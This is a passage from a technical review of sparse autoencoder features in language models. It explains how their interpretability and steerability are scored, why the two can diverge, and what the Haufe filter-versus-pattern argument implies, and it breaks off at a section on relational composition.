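# Interpretability and steerability of sparse features: how each is measured and when they conflict

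## What sparse features are, and what it means to name or steer one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can look at one at a time. An SAE can have from a few hundred to tens of millions of features, of which only a small fraction are active at any moment. Researchers want a feature to be interpretable, meaning that a person or another model can describe what it represents, and steerable, meaning that turning it up or down reliably changes the language model's output in the expected way. Different tests measure these two properties, and many features pass the tests for only one.

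### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vector passes through a series of layers, and the model then converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Steering depends on this arrangement, because a vector that a researcher adds to the stream at one layer reaches all the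 later layers, just as a layer's own output would.

Looking for meaning in the activations one neuron (one unit of a layer) at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is its own combination of many neurons. There are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles to one another, so they interfere a little. The interference does little harm because a given text involves very few of the concepts, and some, such as Korean prose and HTTP requests, seldom appear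 together.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

If concepts are directions, and few of them are present at once, then it should be possible to recover them by looking for a large set of directions of which a few at a time add up to the observed activations. An SAE is a cheap way of doing that search. The version below comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Let $x$ be the residual stream vector at one token. The encoder computes an activation for every feature $i$:

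$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The feature is therefore off unless $x$ points far enough along $w_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from whichever features are on:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. Each feature therefore has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which may differ.

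Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total feature activity and is weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to match, without changing the rebuilt vector. Other designs fix the length of every $d_i$ at 1, penalise the number of active features directly, or keep only the few largest activations.

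The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on one token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all with an L0 below 300. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features failed to capture up to 35% of it.

The first term of the loss measures only how close $\hat{x}$ is to $x$, and the second only how much feature activity the reconstruction uses, so neither rewards a feature for being nameable or steerable. The hope that nameable features will emerge anyway rests on superposition. If the model's own concepts are sparse, then the most economical sparse description should recover them. This has held to some extent, since Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a low loss tend to have interpretable features, though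 they call the loss an imperfect proxy.

Steerability is even further from the training objective, because the loss does not depend on what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage. An SAE trained only on activations could in theory learn patterns in the text that play no part in the network's computation, so if its features have sensible effects on the output, those effects are independent evidence that the features are real. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) caution in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* that we should not assume features are useful for steering, since this is not a primary goal of training.

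### How a feature gets its name

After training, features have index numbers but no labels. To name one, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record how strongly the feature is active on each token, and collect the passages where it is most active. The next step is to write a short description of what those passages have in common. Because there are millions of features, researchers nearly always use another language model to do this. Usually a language model also tests the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active in text that wasn't used to write it. The success rate of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

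Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that a name produced this way is based only on the feature's activations, not on its effect on the model's behaviour. The name also depends mainly on the strongest activations, which can be a small and unrepresentative part of the times the feature is on.

Another way to read a feature starts from its decoder direction. The logit lens takes a vector from inside the model and applies the model's final step to it, which turns the last layer's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applied to a decoder direction, it lists the tokens that the feature would make more likely if its direction went straight to that final step, skipping any layers in between.

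### Adding and clamping

To steer with a feature is to change its activation, or add its decoder direction to the residual stream, while the model is running. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, the new vector is

$$x' = x + (\alpha\, m_i)\, d_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering factor, $d_i$ has length 1, and $m_i$ is a typical activation for the feature, for instance the highest it reaches in ordinary text. The scale $m_i$ is there because some features run at much larger values than others. With it, a factor of 2 means a push twice as large as the feature's own maximum, whichever feature it is. A negative factor pushes the other way.

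The alternative is to clamp the feature, which means holding its activation at a chosen value $c$ whatever the text. Templeton and colleagues do this in several steps. They run $x$ through the SAE and set aside the part it fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$. They replace $f_i(x)$ with $c$, decode again, and add the leftover part back. Since the decoder only multiplies and adds, everything except feature $i$ cancels, and with $d_i$ again at length 1 the result is

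$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Adding therefore changes the feature's activation by the same amount at every token, while clamping changes it by whatever amount is needed to reach $c$. If a feature's maximum is 4 and the steering factor is 2, adding raises the activation by 8, so a token at 0 goes to 8 and a token at 3 goes to 11. Clamping at 8 sets both to 8. The two methods give the same result wherever the feature was off, which for a sparse feature is most of the time, and differ on text that already contains the concept.

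Sources differ in how they steer features. Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the guide to a public website where anyone can browse and steer features, gives adding as the default. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a replication of Anthropic's work on an open model, clamping brought the concept into the text more effectively than adding, without harming fluency. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had found the opposite in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares steering methods on Google's Gemma models. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) add to the feature's activation, measure the push in units of the most active feature's activation on the prompt, and pass on only the rebuilt vector, without the leftover part. Because of these differences, a steering factor of 10 is not the same push in every paper.

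Researchers find the right steering strength by trial and error. To get interesting effects, Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature to values outside the range it reached in text. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, while steering changes only one. If the steering is too strong (say, 100 times the feature's maximum), the model typically breaks down and may repeat a single token indefinitely.

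### The bridge and the school

The best-known example of steering uses a feature from the largest of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

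The procedure did not guarantee that agreement, because the name came from texts in which the feature was active and the steering test used prompts in which it was not. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public try the steered model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model advised using ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

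Even here, the name fits only part of the feature's activation range. Weaker activations covered other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and assorted monuments. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the paper, the median text that activated the feature was irrelevant to the bridge on Anthropic's own rating scale. The demonstration used activations at the high end of the range, where the name was most accurate.

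Still, it encouraged a general expectation that what activates a feature also tells you what the feature will do. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already listed, among the conditions for a useful set of features, that a feature's effects should be consistent with the contexts that activate it. In one of their examples, turning up a feature for Arabic script made Arabic characters more likely. But their model had a single layer, so its features acted on the output almost directly. With the bridge, the expectation seemed to hold in a full-sized production model, and Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) cites that result as a reason to think that steering might change outputs in specific, interpretable ways. Everyday use of SAEs relies on the same assumption. On Neuronpedia, for example, a user searches for a feature by its description and then moves a slider to set its strength.

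Anthropic's researchers later tested 29 features quantitatively and concluded that there is "no inherent reason" why the contexts that activate a feature should correspond to its effect on the output. Ronge and colleagues repeated the main demonstrations on the open model Llama 3.1 and got steering to work, but found it sensitive to the choice of layer, the steering strength and the context.

Arad and colleagues give an example of the gap between a feature's name and its effect when steered. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model is active mostly on the word "primary", and the logit lens supports the same name, since the top five tokens for the feature's decoder direction are all spellings of "primary". They then steered with the feature while the model continued the words "She saw a". Weak steering produced a woman in the distance, dressed in black, and medium steering produced a teacher.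 Strong steering produced the word "school" over and over, with an occasional "education" and only a rare "primary". The later layers evidently responded to the added vector as if the previous word had been "primary", and produced words that tend to follow it.

For contrast, Arad and colleagues show a feature from layer 22 whose top logit lens tokens are all forms of "hair". Steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. Steering too strongly also made the text collapse into repetition, but the repeated word was "hair". None of the tokens that activate this feature most strongly are among its top logit lens tokens, so someone who named it from its activations might well have called it something else and never thought of using it to steer towards hair.

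The bridge feature's name predicts its effect, the "primary" feature has a clear name that doesn't predict its effect, and the "hair" feature has a useful effect that can't be seen from its activations. We can't tell from one example of each how common each case is, or whether researchers who select or train features for interpretability lose some steerability, or vice versa.

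## How interpretability and steerability are scored

To count how many features are interpretable, steerable or both, researchers need a score for each property that is practical to compute for thousands of features. Most of these scores use another language model, called an LLM judge, as the grader. Most also start from a short description of the feature, so a feature can fail because its description is poor.

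### Predicting where a feature is active

The oldest automated score is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for single neurons. A language model reads a description of the unit and predicts how strongly the unit will activate on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) put the cost of simulation at $3,600 or more per 100,000 features and introduced two tests that cost about $600 to $700.

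In detection, the judge sees whole passages and picks out the ones that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the right tokens are marked. Both tests treat the description as a yes-or-no classifier. Paulo and colleagues justify this by noting that an SAE feature is off nearly everywhere, so knowing when it is on captures most of its behaviour.

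*SAEBench* (2025), the standard suite of SAE tests, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, uses a form of detection. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran it as follows. They drew 200 random features from each SAE. For each feature, the model GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the passages that activated it most and wrote a description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then saw 100 other passages, 50 that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not, and predicted from the description which were which. The score is the share of correct predictions:

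$$\text{AutoInterp} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $M$ is the number of passages, $y_m$ is 1 if passage $m$ activates the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's prediction. If the judge gets 88 of 100 passages right, the feature scores 0.88. Guessing would score about 0.5. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used 20 passages per neuron. Neurons averaged 0.565 in an ordinary small transformer and 0.866 in a model designed to have few active neurons.

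The random passages make the test easier than it looks. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so a random passage seldom contains anything close to the feature's subject. If a feature is active on "bank" only when the word means a riverbank, the description "the word bank" will still score well, because few of the random passages mention either kind of bank.

A description's score also depends on which passages are used to write it. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on buffers, cushions and zones, and also on the television character Buffy. When the describing model was given only the strongest activations, it wrote about buffers that separate or protect things, and the description scored 0.74 on detection. A description written from the full range of activations mentioned Buffy and scored 0.93. For another feature, the strongest activations worked better. They produced a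 clear description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the full range produced a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

Detection and fuzzing can also give the same description different scores. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the description "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but such verbs are so common that it could not tell which passages would activate the feature. People's ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted their passages had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

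*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs without an LLM judge by comparing an SAE's behaviour on pairs of contrasting stories. Its results have a rank correlation of over 70% with SAEBench's.

For image models, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues score interpretability with a tool called CLIP-Dissect in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. CLIP is a pair of networks that place images and text in a shared space, where an image lies close to a caption that fits it. CLIP-Dissect takes a large set of images and a fixed list of concepts (1,197 in the paper's main analysis), and uses CLIP to rate how well each image fits each concept. It then names the feature after the concept whose ratings best match the feature's activations across the images. The closeness of that match is the interpretability score. The method takes little compute, but a feature with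 a clear meaning that isn't on the list gets a poor name and a low score.

The monosemanticity score, also for image models, uses the similarity between images instead of names. It averages this similarity over pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. A feature that is active only on dishwashers scores high, while one that is active on both dishwashers and parrots scores low. The similarities come from another network, so a high score means that this network represents the images similarly, but a person might not be able to name what they share.

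### Grading the steered output

The usual steering score for language models comes from AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. For SAEs, the concept to steer towards is the feature's description on Neuronpedia. The model answers 10 everyday instructions, in up to 128 tokens each, while a feature pushes it towards the concept at one of 14 steering factors. An LLM judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

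$$\text{Steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, slightly less than the ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Text that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction therefore scores 0, as does an otherwise perfect answer that leaves out the concept.

With whole-number ratings, a single answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A feature that averages 0.5 must therefore have scored 0 on at least half its answers. The average for SAE features in AxBench was 0.165, so at least five in six answers scored 0. Averages this low mainly reflect how often steering works at all, and we can learn very little from them about how good the successful answers are.

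Half of the instructions are used to choose the best steering factor, and the other half to compute the reported score. In AxBench, this leaves five test answers per feature, so changing one answer from 0 to 2 moves the feature's score by 0.4. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions per feature and averaged over repeated splits to reduce this noise. They say that AxBench used one factor for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose it separately for each concept.

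A simpler approach is to measure how similar the steered output is to the feature's label. Kulkarni and colleagues do this with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They show it a blank white image, set one feature to a fixed value, and ask for one word saying what is in the picture. A separate language model turns that word and the feature's CLIP-Dissect label into vectors, and the steering score is their cosine similarity. A feature labelled "dishwasher" produced "dishwasher", and one labelled "file cabinet" produced "fax". The blank image removes competing content, and a one-word answer is too short to judge for fluency, so a feature can score well without being useful for steering a paragraph.

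Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring reverses the task. Instead of rating the text against a concept, a language model reads the text, and the score is how much more probable it then finds the feature's description:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{unsteered text})\big]$$

Here $z$ is the description and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts. If the log-probability of the description rises from −6 to −4, $S$ is 2 and the description has become about seven times as probable. Strong enough steering can make almost any feature easy to describe, because the model repeats itself. To prevent this, Paulo and colleagues adjust the strength for each feature until steering changes the model's next-token probabilities by a set KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). AxBench instead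 uses the strength that works best for each feature, however much that disturbs the model. Intervention scoring uses at most eight new tokens and doesn't separately check fluency or relevance.

### Names for causes and names for effects

Intervention scoring also uses a different kind of description. The describing model is given a few prompts and the tokens that became more probable when the feature was turned up, but not the passages that activate the feature. It then summarises what the feature promotes. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its effect is easy to name, but there is no simple description of the texts that activate it, and its detection score is only 0.6.

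*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, develops this distinction. An input-centric description covers what activates the feature, and an output-centric one covers what the feature does to the output. The usual method, which the paper calls MaxAct, produces an input-centric description from the texts that activate the feature most. The paper adds two output-centric methods that need little compute. One uses the tokens that the logit lens gives for the feature, and the other amplifies the feature and records which tokens gain the most probability. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then test how well each description predicts the feature's activations and the effect of steering. Combining all three methods gave the best results on both tests. The output-centric description was often a more abstract version of the input-centric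 one, and sometimes the two together suggested a meaning that neither had alone.

Part of the conflict between interpretability and steerability comes from how a feature is named. The "primary" feature in the example from Arad and colleagues fails a steering test under that name, because strong steering produces "school". It could pass under the name "school", at a strength that leaves the text fluent, but that name would be a poor guide to which texts activate the feature. Whether such a feature counts as both interpretable and steerable depends on whether one name has to pass both tests. One name has to pass both for someone who searches for a feature by its description and then turns it up. Someone who only wants a well-understood way to change the output can use the output-centric name alone.

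Arad and colleagues give each feature one score for its activating tokens and another for its effect on the output, without using written descriptions. But some features have no stable effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) discusses features that help a model copy an earlier word or apply a rule from the prompt. Such a feature may promote a different word in each context, even though its function stays the same.

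### One label in both scores

Most steering scores measure whether the output matches the feature's label, which usually comes from the feature's activations. If the label is wrong, the judge looks for the wrong concept and gives a low score or zero to a feature that steers well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in AxBench and attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to it. They took their labels from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions, which often name individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

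Better labels may improve steering scores, though the evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues also chose, for each concept, the feature that best detected it in labelled text. Average detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 (on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but the steering score stayed at about 0.16. Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the automatic descriptions and matched features to the tags that users had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They got much higher steering scores, but they had also removed features with little effect on the output, so the higher scores can't be attributed to the new labels alone.

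Using the same label for both scores also distorts comparisons between the two properties. Kulkarni and colleagues use the CLIP-Dissect label for both, so a poor label tends to lower both scores. Differences in label quality alone would therefore make interpretability and steerability look positively related, even if they weren't. Paulo and colleagues gave each score its own description, input-centric for fuzzing and output-centric for intervention scoring, and found a slight negative correlation in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. In the early layers, intervention scores were low for nearly all features, and there was little correlation.

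### How much the scores depend on the set-up

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much interpretability scores change when the SAE stays the same and something else changes. They scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one choice at a time. For each choice they calculated a reliability figure, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

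$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Reliability here compares the variance between features with the variance within one feature across repeated measurements, and values below 0.5 count as poor. For detection scores, reliability was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other when the description was reworded, and 0.75 and 0.85 when a different model wrote the description. But it was only 0.18 and 0.07 when a new random sample of activating passages was drawn from the same collection of text. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing, the score that agreed best with human raters in Paulo and colleagues' work, was unreliable under every change.

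Noise of this size hides real relationships. By the standard formula, measurement error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If interpretability and steerability were perfectly correlated, and we measured steerability without error, an interpretability score with a reliability of 0.18 would still reduce the observed correlation to about 0.42. A weak correlation between single-feature scores is therefore poor evidence that the two properties are unrelated.

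Averages over a whole SAE are much steadier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's interpretability score five times on one SAE with different random seeds and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. By that measure, a difference of more than 0.016 between two SAEs is unlikely to be noise from the scoring. Training adds more noise. When Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, the interpretability score did not reliably distinguish the variants. Chanin also could not check whether the score measures what it should. That would require an SAE whose true features are known, and the artificial data that provides one has no text to describe.

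The score also depends on the judge. Using the same descriptions, Paulo and colleagues got a median detection score of 0.74 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.70 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Steering scores depend on at least as many choices. Wu and colleagues found that a larger steering factor lowers the instruction rating for every method. The concept rating keeps rising with the factor in later layers, but in earlier layers it rises and then falls, so a feature's rank can depend on which factors are tested. Paulo and colleagues found higher intervention scores in later layers. Their prompts end at the first token that activates the feature, so they test whether the feature can strengthen something already in the text. AxBench's instructions have no particular connection to the concept, so they test whether the feature can introduce something new.

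### Scores on random networks

If interpretability scores measure what a network has learned, they should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each normal model and on several random versions, including the model before any training and the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread. As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared. An LLM judge then gave fuzzing scores to 100 features from each SAE.

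In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one. This fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer networks.

The features from random networks were mostly active on a single token or a few distinct ones. Even a random network gives similar vectors to different occurrences of the same word, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and a judge can easily confirm the description. In later layers, the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens while the random models' features did not, but the fuzzing score does not measure this difference. A network with random weights produces nonsense, so nobody can steer it towards a concept, yet its features can score as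 well as those of a working model. A high interpretability score alone is therefore no evidence that a feature has any useful effect.

The score drops if the SAE itself is random. Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of 0.55 from an untrained SAE on a trained model, compared with 0.76 from a trained SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues tested cases between these two by training SAEs in which one part stays random. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives the results for one SAE design (BatchTopK) in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each frozen part, it uses the better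 of two random starting points.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well a single feature classifies texts, for instance by language or sentiment. RAVEL tests causal editing. For example, researchers copy the activations of selected features from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

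The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability, close to the fully trained version's 0.90. This makes sense because the score depends only on when features are active, and the soft-frozen version's encoder was free to learn. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

No single baseline matches fully trained SAEs on everything. The paper's summary says that the baselines match them, but the baseline score for probing (0.69, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs) comes from the frozen decoder, while the one for causal editing (0.73, against 0.72) comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Across three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

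The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this model's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any decoder direction, but a direction can represent much of a concept without pointing straight at it. Their stricter test is harder to dismiss, because the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 with the limit at 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of about 0.3.

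For steering, the most relevant figure is the drop from 0.72 to 0.55 when the decoder directions can't move at all, which suggests that learned directions matter for changing the output. However, RAVEL tests many features together rather than single features. When Hoang and colleagues used it to find features for the countries of cities, it selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of the about 65,000 features in each SAE. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 in layer 19, so the scores there hardly differed between trained and random SAEs. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design show that it clearly beats these baselines.

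The table below sets out what each score rewards and what it misses.

| Score | Description it uses | Rewards | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Input-centric | Predicting the activation on each token | Any effect on the output |
| Detection (SAEBench) | Input-centric | Picking out the passages that activate the feature | Effects on the output; confusion with closely related texts |
| Fuzzing | Input-centric | Recognising the right tokens | Effects on the output; whether the feature depends on context |
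| CLIP-Dissect match | A concept from a fixed list | Activations that follow a listed concept | Concepts not on the list; effects on the output |
| Monosemanticity score | None | Activation on similar images | Whether a person can name the similarity; effects on the output |
| AxBench steering score | Usually input-centric | Fluent, relevant text that contains the labelled concept | Useful effects that the label doesn't mention; how hard a push the feature needed |
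| Similarity of output to label | Usually input-centric | A steered word close to the label | Fluency and relevance in longer text; effects that the label doesn't mention |
| Intervention score | Output-centric | A recognisable effect at a fixed level of disturbance | Relevance to a task; effects beyond the first few tokens |
| RAVEL causal editing | None | Changing one fact and leaving others alone | What any single feature does; open-ended text |

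## Theoretical reasons why a readable feature may not steer

### What "trade-off" can mean

The claim that interpretability and steerability trade off has at least three meanings, and each needs its own evidence.

One possible reason is that interpretability and steerability scores are negatively correlated, so features that are easier to name tend to steer worse. To show this, researchers would have to score an unselected sample of features on both properties and find that one score falls as the other rises. They would also need to use a separate description of each feature for each score, because sharing one description pushes the correlation upwards.

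A weaker claim is that interpretability and steering scores are nearly unrelated. Interpretable features would then steer about as well as any others, but picking features for interpretability would lose most of the gain available from picking them for steering. To support this claim, a study would need to find a correlation close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, between scores reliable enough to reveal a strong relationship if one existed.

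The last claim concerns whole SAEs. Given limits on the number of features, L0 and reconstruction error, perhaps no SAE can be both as interpretable as the most interpretable one and as steerable as the most steerable one. Designers would then face a frontier along which more of one property always means less of the other. To find it, researchers would have to train many SAEs within the same limits but with different aims. The results would show only what existing methods can achieve, and a new design that did better on both properties would move the supposed frontier.

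None of these claims implies another. For example, the most interpretable features in an SAE could also be its best for steering, even if training methods that raise average interpretability lower average steerability. Most of the theory supports the claim that interpretability and steerability are weakly related. It explains how a readable feature can fail to steer, but gives little reason to expect readable features to steer worse than others.

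### Detecting a concept and producing it

The argument with the firmest mathematical basis comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two recording channels. One picks up the signal of interest, $s$, mixed with a distractor such as the heartbeat, $n$. The other picks up only the distractor:

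$$x = (s + n,\; n)$$

We recover the signal by subtracting the second channel from the first. This is the dot product of $x$ with the weights $w = (1, -1)$, and it equals $s$ exactly. But when $s$ rises by 1 and $n$ stays the same, $x$ moves by $(1, 0)$. The cosine between $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 0)$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the vector that reads the signal exactly is 45 degrees away from the direction in which the signal moves $x$.

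Haufe and colleagues call the vector that detects a signal a filter, and the signal's own direction a pattern. A filter has to respond to the signal and cancel everything else in the data, and the cancelling makes its direction differ from the pattern.

Neither vector is a good substitute for the other. Used as a detector, $(1, 0)$ returns $s + n$, which still includes the distractor $n$. Used for steering, $(1, -1)$ also changes the distractor. It equals $2 \cdot (1, 0) - (1, 1)$, where $(1, 1)$ is the distractor's direction, so adding it raises the signal by 2 and lowers the distractor by 1. Adding $(1, 0)$ raises only the signal.

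The angle can be larger. In another of their examples, the averages for two experimental conditions differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, which is 63 degrees from the pattern and puts most weight on the second channel, which has no information about the condition. That weight still improves the classifier, whose output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

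Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear filter has exactly one matching pattern, provided that the rest of the data is uncorrelated with the filter's output:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data, which measures how much each pair of channels varies together. In the heartbeat example, with $s$ and $n$ uncorrelated, $\Sigma_x w$ is $(\mathrm{Var}(s), 0)$, and dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ gives the correct pattern, $(1, 0)$. The filter and pattern point the same way only if $\Sigma_x w$ is a multiple of $w$, as when the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Brain data rarely meets that condition, and a residual stream in superposition is unlikely to.

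Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply the formula to language models. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern that matches their linear classifier is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In three models, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that steered best. Sadeghi and Becker did not test SAE features.

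An SAE uses one vector, the encoder direction, to detect a feature and another, the decoder direction, to reconstruct the input from it. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Haufe and colleagues as a reason to treat the decoder directions as the features, and not to expect encoder directions to represent concepts cleanly. Haufe and colleagues show that a pattern is also the vector that rebuilds the data from the filter's output with the least squared error. Apart from the sparsity penalty, decoder training solves the same problem for all the features at once. The theorem covers only linear filters, and an SAE's encoder is not linear because it sets negative values to zero, so the argument is a strong analogy for SAEs and not a proof.

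Researchers normally steer with a feature's decoder direction, which avoids the simplest mistake, steering with its encoder direction. But interpretability tests measure only when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. If someone swapped the decoder directions of two features after training, the features would keep their detection scores but exchange their steering effects. Training prevents such a swap because it would ruin the reconstruction, but it doesn't prevent mismatches between encoder and decoder that leave the reconstruction intact.

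Haufe and colleagues also warn that a pattern is only as correct as the decomposition behind it. If an SAE has merged two concepts that often appear together, the decoder direction will contain both, however accurately it matches the feature's activations. Even a correct pattern describes only how a concept shows up at one layer, not how later layers will respond.

### Several features for one concept

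A concept may also have more than one direction. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, imagine a layer that does nothing except add information about the previous token to the current one:

$$t'_i = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

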